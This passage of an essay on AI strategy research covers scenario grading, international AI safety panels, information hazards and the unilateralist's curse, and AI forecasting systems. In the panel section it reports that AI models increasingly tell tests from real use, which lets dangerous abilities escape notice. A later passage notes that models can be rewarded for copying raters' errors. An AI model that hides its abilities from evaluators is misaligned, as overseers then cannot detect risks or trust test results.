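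A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong as a single prediction. If it contained 20 independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them came true would be about 1%. So the team graded the speed of events. It estimated that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years and one month at 65% of the pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

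If those figures are right, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was a much better guide to 2025 than a scenario in which progress stopped. Few strategic writers publish anything specific enough to grade. However, the team graded its own predictions, and an average pace can combine some that came true early with others that failed. The grade is also weak evidence about the most alarming part of the story, which depends on what goals future AI systems will have.

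### Panels with government nominees

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England requested the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a writing team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio as chair, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives technical feedback, but the writers have full discretion over the text. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

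Outside specialists read early drafts. A group of senior researchers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a combined draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part, so they could correct mistakes about their own systems but also press for gentler wording. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. Readers of the panel's report see only the final text, without the objections and answers that Carlsmith's readers can see side by side.

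The contributors disagree about a lot. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. The chair does not ask them to settle their disagreements. Bengio and colleagues describe both sides of a dispute, list the gaps in the evidence and make no policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government.

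The chapter on AI progress shows the effect. It uses four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, all of which the OECD considers plausible.

| Progress to 2030 | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Longer computer tasks, as a useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
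| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The range is wide partly because differences in growth rates compound. Studies suggest that developers need between two and six times less computing power each year to reach the same performance. Over five years, that would make training between 32 and nearly 7,800 times more efficient. Experts also disagree about whether data, energy or money will run short, and whether AI systems will speed up AI research. In one pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would soon happen in two years, while superforecasters gave 8%.

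Bengio and his colleagues found little agreement about which of the four scenarios is most likely, and they don't assign probabilities to them. A minister can use the scenarios to see what to prepare for, but not to decide how much to spend on each.

### A narrower kind of agreement

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this trouble by addressing the easier question of which technical safety research deserves attention. A committee of eight wrote a draft based on existing lists of priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in April 2025 and sent in comments, and the writers revised it several times to keep the points of broad agreement.

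The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and someone from MIRI, which wants a halt to dangerous AI development. They could agree because better tests and safeguards help all of them. Song and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Song and colleagues left out AI policy research, which excluded most of the strategic questions that divide the participants. They also did not claim that their definitions of terms were better than other people's.

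A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition two months later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth main area of research, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The process can therefore respond to events within a year, at least by adding a topic.

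### Speed and error-checking

Panels are slow for a field that changes this fast. The February 2026 report covered evidence published before December 2025 and stated that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. At the report's trend of doubling every seven months, reaching three hours would have taken a year and a half, but METR reported just over three hours for a new model by May. Bengio and his colleagues admit that reviews like theirs are static snapshots. A small team can update a scenario at any time, and a single author can change a number in an afternoon.

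Larger groups of reviewers don't catch every error either. The panel's summary of AI progress puts growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at 125-fold by 2030. A few pages later, growth at the current rate of fivefold a year is said to give roughly 3,000-fold by 2030. At that rate, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold takes five. The two figures may start from different dates, but the panel doesn't explain the difference. When more than 100 people contribute to a long document, each may assume that someone else has compared the numbers.

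Open data can help more than adding people. When Good Judgment, which organised the superforecasters, sent Carlsmith their answers, he noticed that one forecaster's figures did not match the text of their review. Another had given two answers based on two definitions, which distorted the median. He could find both problems because he had each person's number and reasons, and he corrected the public spreadsheet.

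### Do panels water down their claims?

Critics of panels argue that a text that a hundred people can accept will leave out the boldest and perhaps the most important claims. The four scenarios for 2030 support this criticism, since almost no outcome would prove them wrong. Similarly, the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came close to agreeing only on a much broader question.

Defenders reply that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from opponents. Suppose a warning about AI is equally likely to be true or false. Worried experts would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so their endorsement raises its probability only to 60%. Sceptics would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so their endorsement raises the probability to 86%. Independent endorsements from both groups raise it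 to 90%.

This reply works only if people judge a fixed claim. If the organisers soften the wording until sceptics are as likely to accept the claim when it is false as when it is true, their acceptance is no evidence for it. Agreement is therefore most informative about specific claims. One such claim in the 2026 report is that AI models have increasingly learned to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. This is awkward for the companies that run the tests, whose staff were among the reviewers. But because of the disclaimer, readers can't treat the absence of an objection as endorsement.

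The three kinds of document also share contributors, so they are not fully independent. Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report, co-wrote *AI 2027* and informally reviewed the 2026 panel report. Davidson, who wrote one of Open Philanthropy's reports, was in the panel's writing group. If the documents agree about something, part of the reason may be that the same people worked on them.

A panel could keep its cautious text and also publish its contributors' bolder views. Carlsmith published each reviewer's probabilities alongside his own. Bengio's panel could publish each contributor's probabilities for the four scenarios, anonymously if necessary, so that a government could see whether two contributors or fifty were worried about rapid acceleration.

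### Who acts on the results?

Open Philanthropy commissioned its reports to guide its own spending, so an author could talk directly to the people who made the spending decisions. Muehlhauser's clearest example of a report that changed a decision is one on animal welfare, which helped persuade the funder to expand its grants to help fish. But a report for a single funder has little authority elsewhere, and governments have no obligation to read it.

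*AI 2027* has no official standing either, but its team has included policymakers in the tabletop exercises. A participant who plays a president for an afternoon may remember the pressure to race better than any probability estimate.

The International AI Safety Report has the strongest claim to official attention. Governments asked for it and nominated its advisers, and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. A civil servant can cite it without seeming to take a side. But it makes no recommendations, so a government can welcome it without changing what it does.

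Even full agreement on the science may not be enough to prevent AI incidents. The 2026 Singapore meeting concluded that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods. The Singapore Consensus leaves the choice of incentives to others because it is a policy question.

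## What is gained and lost when strategic work is kept private?

Carlsmith published his reviewers' objections alongside his report, so anyone can check how he dealt with them. Other work in AI strategy stays in shared documents that only a small circle of colleagues can read, and outsiders may not know it exists.

### How common is private work?

Most of the evidence comes from remarks by people in or near the field. In an exchange on LessWrong that began in 2012, one reader accused a writer of discouraging newcomers by telling them to catch up with insiders' unpublished knowledge first. The writer replied that this reader could probably work out much of what Bostrom and a few others knew and had not written down, but was not sure that many others could. A third participant thought newcomers should write anyway, because even if they rediscovered only 5% of what insiders knew, far more people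 could then check it.

Someone in the same discussion tried to make more work public by lowering the standard of writing. A rough sketch takes much less time than a well-referenced analysis, so this person posted some quick thoughts on one strategic question. They later judged that the experiment had failed, although one reader found the post useful.

Some years later, a commenter on Rozendal and colleagues' case for strategy research said they had heard that people at places like FHI and OpenAI discussed AI strategy a "fair bit" in private, for example in Google documents. The commenter had also posted strategic ideas publicly and got little response from professionals. Another participant guessed that people at FHI or OpenAI had plenty of colleagues who could give quick feedback, and so had little reason to look for it on a forum.

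Forethought still circulates some of its work only as private documents. There seems to be no public count of such documents, so we can't tell whether they make up a tenth of strategic research or most of it.

### Reasons for keeping work private

The most serious reason for keeping strategic work private is that true information can be dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a capable developer needs. Discussing what is already public can also create an attention hazard, because someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of methods to consider, and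 a debate about the most worrying ones shortens the search.

AI strategists seldom handle dangerous data such as a pathogen's sequence, so they mainly have to worry about spreading a dangerous idea or drawing attention to one. Suppose a researcher concludes that the first state to build very capable AI could disarm its rivals. Publishing this might persuade governments to negotiate or to race. Secrecy also has dangers. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

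People also keep work private for more ordinary reasons. They are often more willing to admit doubts, or to criticise a funder or a government, in a document that only a few colleagues will read. They can also work faster if they don't have to polish every draft. Some worry about their reputations. Bostrom points out that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, or hide behind needless formalism when they work on it. A private draft lets them explore it with less risk to their careers.

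### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning people will publish too many harmful ideas if each decides alone. Suppose 20 researchers have the same harmful idea, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. For N researchers who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

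*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner of an auction to have overestimated the item's value. In the paper's fuller model, each person's estimate of an idea's value is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone has a 16% chance of thinking the idea good. With four people, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the harm arises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

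Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm. It may be too soon to say whether they were wrong. Thomas Austin was more clearly wrong when he had a dozen or two European rabbits imported to Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

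The 64% figure assumes that the researchers judge independently. If all 20 learned from the same teachers and would make the same mistake, the chance of publication falls towards 5%. A field whose members think alike therefore suffers less from the curse, but it will be worse at noticing when everyone is wrong.

The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of 20 readers can block a draft, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a useful paper dangerous, there is a 64% chance that the paper stays private. A network in which nobody publishes over a colleague's objection would have this bias towards secrecy.

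### Can researchers avoid the curse without suppressing good work?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. One of the three ways they suggest to follow it is for people to share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. But sharing dangerous evidence adds to the risk, and well-informed people often still disagree.

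People can also correct their own judgement by asking what the idea is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against publishing it. In one version of the model, someone should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 when two people could act, or more than 1 when four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise rejects the view that the curse affects all decision-makers, however rational. But in practice a strategist has to guess how many others have had the same idea, which is hard if they are all keeping quiet.

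The last option is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means deferring to the group in action while keeping one's own opinion. The group might follow existing rules or hold a vote. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. This approach suits laboratory research better than AI strategy, because a microbiologist can defend an experiment in print without carrying it out, while the disputed action in strategy is often publishing the opinion itself.

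A group's choice of rule makes a large difference. The table is again based on 20 independent researchers, each assumed to have a 5% chance of judging a harmful idea safe and a 60% chance of recognising a useful idea as safe.

| Rule for publishing | Chance of publishing a harmful idea | Chance of publishing a useful idea |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 64% | Almost 100% |
| One person chosen at random decides | 5% | 60% |
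| At least three must be in favour | 8% | Almost 100% |
| At least five must be in favour | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| A majority must be in favour | Almost 0% | 76% |
| Everyone must be in favour | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With these numbers, requiring five supporters removes nearly all the danger and suppresses almost nothing worth publishing. The rule would work less well if the researchers tended to make the same errors, and all of them have to see the idea before voting. Still, a group can greatly reduce the curse without giving anyone a veto.

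Some critics think that even mild deference does more harm than good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, lists people who did good by acting alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already have many reasons to conform, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the need for funding, and that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a publication should have to describe the specific harm. One reader preferred to separate thought from action, because agreement is good evidence only when people feel free to disagree.

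Bostrom and colleagues anticipated much of this. They admit that universal conformity might not have improved history, but suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may also have less natural restraint than scholars in earlier centuries.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often limit the harm the curse causes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials should catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and thinks future AI involves all three. Even so, much strategic writing seems closer to the malaria drug. A bad proposal for an international research project has to get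 past many officials before it can hurt anyone. Extra caution makes more sense for the few papers that could do harm as soon as the wrong person reads them.

### What privacy costs

Groups that can't see each other's work will sometimes repeat it. If ten groups each choose one of ten questions at random, they will cover only six or seven on average. Repetition has some value if the groups compare their answers, since two groups that separately reach the same conclusion provide better evidence than one. Groups that keep their conclusions private lose this benefit.

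Private work also gets less criticism from outsiders, such as the readers who caught FRI's mistake about its LEAP survey. Reviewers inside a private network are more likely to share the author's assumptions. Armstrong describes a similar weakness in research that modified flu viruses. When challenged, the scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own, although these checks were not designed for rare disasters.

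Outsiders can't tell whether private research is any good. One participant in the discussion of Rozendal and colleagues' article asked how anyone would know if private strategy research was succeeding. This person saw few outstanding results and concluded that the research either was not happening or was failing. The best results may also have gone straight to decision-makers, but a donor who couldn't see those results would have to take this on trust.

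Newcomers probably lose the most. If Flynn was right that past work is the only good sign of an aptitude for disentanglement, newcomers can't show that aptitude when their work stays private, and they will find the work harder to do if they can't read the latest research. Privacy may also put good candidates off. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and that the most capable young ones have the most to gain from showing their skill. The same is probably true of young strategists.

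### How narrow is the circle?

These losses are greater if the people with access resemble each other. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the wider field of existential risk studies for its narrow membership and values. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from billionaires and millionaires, some of whom also have advisory positions.

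According to Cremer and Kemp, the dominant approach combines three uncommon beliefs: that it is valuable for humans to develop into something beyond human, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. These beliefs could be right, but researchers who share them may build them into estimates of risk without noticing. For example, Cremer and Kemp object that the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest risk of the coming century, yet recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. A British think tank then repeated the advice to policymakers.

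Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, to separate the study of risks from the ethics of extinction, and to recruit people with different values. They would also put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who will bear the consequences. Their argument about values is the strongest, because expertise cannot determine which risks other people should accept. Their claim that diverse groups also judge more accurately is weaker, since it relies partly on Hong and Page's disputed model. The range of recommendations in AI strategy has also widened, since MIRI favoured a halt in its 2025 agenda. But citizens can assess only published proposals, so they cannot check private advice to governments.

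The reaction to the paper became part of the dispute. When an early version came out, Cremer wrote that it had been through 28 drafts and more than 20 reviewers, and that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication for fear of offending funders. The same people had earlier told Cremer and her co-author that the community was already diverse and that no single approach dominated it. In a later debate, a researcher called the effective altruism movement unusually open to criticism and asked for other cases of critics who had suffered for it. The reply was that frightened critics do not publish, so few cases would come to light. This is true, but few cases would also come to light if hardly anyone was afraid. After Cremer's account appeared, one person offered to consider funding critical work or to pass proposals on to others, which might show how many critics had been holding back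 for lack of support.

Another critic argued that, on a generous count, only about 20,000 people worldwide belong to the effective altruism movement or the overlapping community around LessWrong. They include perhaps 170 of America's 1.3 million lawyers and 5,650 of its 4.4 million software engineers. The critic advised reading the existing literature, hiring from outside and talking to specialists, since an hour or two with one could save months of work.

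Some readers objected that reading takes time away from thinking, and that people who read too much adopt other people's framing. This may be a fair warning about disentanglement, but it is not a good reason to avoid consulting lawyers on legal questions. The rarity of an aptitude for framing doesn't justify keeping the field closed either. If one person in 100,000 has this aptitude, about 12,000 people in the developed world do. Even if members of these communities were 100 times as likely as others to have it, only about 20 of the 12,000 would be members.

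### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

In the discussion of Rozendal and colleagues' article, one participant thought that public strategy research was probably harmful on balance, because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would cause confusion. A defender of the article offered two counterexamples, Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* and the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The first participant replied that a private process can produce good public results, and doubted that public discussion would have led to Drexler's report. The objection was therefore mainly to working in public, which leaves room for publishing the finished work.

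A draft-sharing network is one way to do this. The article's defender said that a network for sharing hazardous drafts already existed, though its rules could be much better. A larger network provides more criticism but makes leaks more likely. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking a draft, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten readers and 40% with fifty. If members invite only their friends, the network will also reproduce the field's blind spots, so an organiser might reserve some places for people who have never worked in AI strategy, such as former diplomats.

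Authors can also release a paper in stages. A few readers first check it for hazards, a larger group then tests the argument, and the public sees it last. This order makes sense because nobody can take back a published idea. However, a draft can get stuck at an early stage because its author has moved on to something else.

If part of a paper is too dangerous to release, the author can publish a summary of the rest. This works well for data hazards, since the author can leave out the data, but badly for idea hazards, where the summary may reveal the idea. Readers also have to trust the author about the missing steps. A research group could earn some of that trust by giving dated copies of its private forecasts to an outsider, who would publish them once the outcomes were known.

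Bostrom treats openness as a matter of degree, and thinks AI developers should probably let outsiders contribute to their safety work and supervise their plans and goals, even if they keep other things private. A strategy group could similarly publish its current questions, its sources of money and the policies it privately recommends to governments. Publishing the policies matters most, because they can affect people who have never heard of the group.

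Some reasons for privacy also last longer than others. A draft kept private because it is rough can be published once its author has tidied it, whereas a real information hazard may last for decades. A group could therefore agree to publish every paper after a year unless someone can tell the others what specific harm publication would do.

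## Can AI systems do part of this work, and whom does that favour?

Most evidence that AI systems can help with strategic research comes from short-run forecasting, where researchers can soon check predictions against outcomes. There is much less evidence about the vague conceptual work that Flynn called disentanglement, because nobody has a reliable way to score the answers.

### Forecasts that events will soon check

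Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a "scaffold", a program that takes them through the job in steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one by the company Cassi AI. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, keeps relevant, recent results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

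These systems are fast and thorough. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in July, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

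However, each cup has only about fifty questions, so the ranking depends a lot on luck, and the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus runs a better test, in which ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions as the bots. The organisers use separate questions to pick the ten best bots, then compare the bots' combined forecasts with those of the professionals. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, they divide the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, take the natural logarithm and multiply by 100. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well.

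The table uses average scores from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts these scores into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome.

| Season | Bots' average score | Typical shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
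| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The gap was not statistically significant in either 2026 season, but this doesn't prove the teams were equal. In spring, both teams answered 99 of the same questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

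The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from its own test, ForecastBench. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar sites. Cassi's system was the most accurate AI entrant. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time.

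The comparison is imperfect, partly because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and newer AI systems answer different questions. Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) staff adjust for this statistically, but they warn that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. FRI is planning a new round with superforecasters, which would address at least part of the objection.

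Good Judgment also points out that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives some entrants the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 had scored worse than the prices they were given. None had clearly beaten the prices after a correction for the number of tests. This correction matters because about 25 of every 500 forecasters with no real advantage would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck.

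The superforecasters' median did not clearly beat the market prices either, so on these questions it would be hard to tell a superforecaster from a program that repeats the market price. Such a program would be no use for most strategic questions, because they have no market price.

### Questions that the tests leave out

Strategists often ask conditional questions, such as what would happen if somebody adopted a policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI found in an earlier test that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

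AI systems might eventually be better than people at separating a policy's effects from the circumstances that lead to it. In the earlier example of a national AI project, the forecaster had to consider only one yes-or-no condition, whether states were in an intense race. Ten such conditions would produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but an AI system could at modest cost. At least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

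FRI is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see the real effect. This gives them a correct answer to compare with the forecast, which they can never get from history. But Freeciv has fixed rules, and a system that forecasts it well may still fail to foresee how a government would respond to a rival's AI project.

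Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among a series of forecasts that were too low. One large surprise may have made all these forecasts wrong together, as in the 2022 tournament, or the usual forecasting methods may work badly for AI.

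Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable. He may be right, because nobody has scored the systems on questions like this. He also admitted it looked bad to reject AI forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

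### Automating the conceptual work

Forethought's 2026 list of projects includes a plan to automate macrostrategy. The aim is to have AI systems capable of this work three to six months sooner than otherwise. These systems might design institutions for digital minds, identify risks from new technologies, or come up with new ideas as important as acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other).

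Under Forethought's plan, researchers would collect examples of good strategic reasoning to train models on, and write benchmarks to measure progress. They would also build scaffolds for strategic work and a replacement for journals and peer review that lets AI researchers build on each other's results. Human managers would learn in advance how to get the most out of the systems. Forethought also wants someone to be ready to spend far more than $100 million on running the models, and to arrange priority access to new ones.

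One of the suggested first steps is a plan to increase the output of macrostrategy research a hundredfold. At that rate, the field would produce as much in three months as it now does in 25 years, so an extra three months could matter a great deal if governments had to make their main decisions about AI within a year or two. But this assumes that the extra work would be as good as today's and that someone would have time to read it. Forethought's figure of three to six months is an estimate that isn't based on any experiment.

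Forethought expects AI systems to remain worse at strategic and philosophical judgement than at skills that are easier to train. Developers can check mathematical answers or run code automatically, millions of times if necessary. Strategic questions rarely have a known correct answer, so people may have to write or rate many examples by hand. The people who normally rate AI answers may not recognise good strategic reasoning, since few people are good at it. Models also have little outstanding macrostrategy to learn from.

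One possible starting point is a dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people. Forethought would like more work of this kind, but thinks useful training would probably take dozens of times as many human ratings. It suggests recruiting graduate students in subjects such as philosophy. Benchmarks would also have to distinguish good reasoning from flattery, agreeableness and the avoidance of taboo conclusions.

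A model trained or tested on human ratings can be rewarded for copying the raters' mistakes as well as their insight. Suppose raters compare pairs of arguments and correctly identify the better one 70% of the time. A model with perfect judgement would agree with a single rater only 70% of the time, while a model that had learned the rater's habits could score higher. If five raters judged each pair independently, their majority verdict would be right about 84% of the time. The gain would be smaller if they had all learned philosophy in the same way and so tended to make the same mistakes. Such a benchmark could help a poor model become as good as its raters, but it would be a weak guide to whether a model had become better than them.

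A developer of decision-analysis tools was more optimistic in 2025, arguing that people underrate AI's potential for strategic thinking. The developer argued that the most trusted commentators rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, which AI systems could plausibly match. Business executives spend much of their time on management and may never have been selected for strategic insight, so they may be easier to outperform than people assume. AI systems have also become good at parts of programming that are hard to check automatically. The developer expected gradual progress, with mediocre systems becoming useful for some tasks long before they could replace the best thinkers.

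One reader objected that if nobody can easily test an AI strategist, people may never trust it enough to use it. The developer replied that people should be just as suspicious of human strategists, most of whom would refuse to be tested, and suggested prediction markets as one possible test. That is a fair reply about forecasts, but prediction markets don't test how well a strategist frames a problem. An AI system, like a person, could have an excellent forecasting record and still divide up a new problem badly.

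Other critics worry about letting AI systems guide decisions about AI. The developer thought that a system twice as good as the best human thinkers could be safer to rely on than those thinkers, and could help decide whether to build a stronger one. A system a hundred times as good might be dangerous, especially if developers reached that level quickly. This is conjecture, which the developer presented as a collection of thoughts without much hard data.

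### Are many copies of a model a crowd?

Running the same model a thousand times costs little, but the copies share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. Suppose that 80% of the variance in a model's errors comes from mistakes it would repeat in every run, and 20% from random variation between runs. Averaging five runs would reduce the expected squared error by 16%, and averaging a thousand would reduce it by just under 20%. No number of copies could be worth more than 1.25 independent judges, by the formula for correlated judges given earlier.

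Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners of its tournaments for AI forecasting bots combine several forecasts. In a survey of bot makers after the spring 2026 season, however, combining forecasts had a slight negative correlation with a bot's score, small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't show that combining forecasts is useless, since the bots differed in many other ways.

Tests of larger groups suggest that the choice of members matters more than their number. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) reports that the best bot in the spring season scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In summer, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, but Wilson found that all 274 together scored −12.08, slightly worse than the ten best had done in 2024.

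If the weaker bots' mistakes had been independent and random, many would have cancelled out. The poor result suggests that the bots made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they used similar models and read the same news. This is only indirect evidence, because the extra bots were also less accurate individually. To measure this directly, researchers would have to compare different models' errors on the same resolved questions, and check whether models from different companies were wrong together less often than copies of one model. One builder whose bot came 11th in spring had already included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of the other models.

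Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse teams of AI agents are more likely to make intellectual breakthroughs than a single superintelligent one. A varied team would search more widely and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. It could also combine cautious agents that follow the evidence closely with bolder ones that speculate. Their example is stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause, most researchers gave up on the idea, but a few dissenters kept it alive until others showed in the 1980s that it was right.

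Singer and Garzino Demo think the benefits of diverse teams come from the structure of difficult problems and so should apply to AI agents as well as people. They support this with examples from the history of science and with formal models, including Hong and Page's disputed theorem. This is a reasonable argument for trying diverse teams of AI agents, but it does not show that today's models differ enough to form one.

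Telling copies of a model to hold different opinions may not make them reason differently. FRI staff told Alexander that an AI forecaster asked to assume the views of people who expect very fast AI progress gives higher estimates on every question about AI, without really working out what those views imply. A human who had believed in fast progress for years would probably have a detailed picture of which events come first and why. If other prompts work as poorly, a panel of twenty invented characters would add variety to the answers but little new reasoning.

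### Who benefits?

Cheap AI systems could let many more people do work that used to require an institution. Forecasts from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and got an answer with 212 sources in five minutes. The system gave a probability of 7%, a rival system 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. Nobody will know which forecast was best until 2040, but a student with no contacts in the field could now afford dozens of them.

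There is also evidence that newcomers can build systems that keep up with those of funded companies in short-run forecasting. Liang's victory is one example, and hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament.

Results still depend on access to the best models. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and that clever prompting cannot make up for a much weaker model. If a company gave a favoured partner its new model nine months before everyone else, the partner could match the best outsiders without building a good scaffold, and would be well ahead of them if it built one.

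Forethought's plan would depend even more on money and access. At $200,000 per person per year, $100 million would pay for everyone at GovAI, LawAI and Forethought for about six years. Only a few donors, companies and governments could spend more than that on running models for strategic research. It isn't clear how much the spending would improve the results, though. Expensive systems had no decisive advantage over Liang's in the Metaculus Cup, but conceptual work might benefit more from long and costly searches.

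In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen predicts that people without expensive AI tools will soon be unable to make money on prediction markets. He sells such tools, but the prediction is plausible because one trader's profit on these markets usually comes from another's loss. In research, by contrast, if a rich organisation uses its computing budget to find a better framing of a strategic question and publishes it, everyone else can use the result. The organisation would still decide which questions to study, though, and outsiders would not benefit if it kept the answers private.

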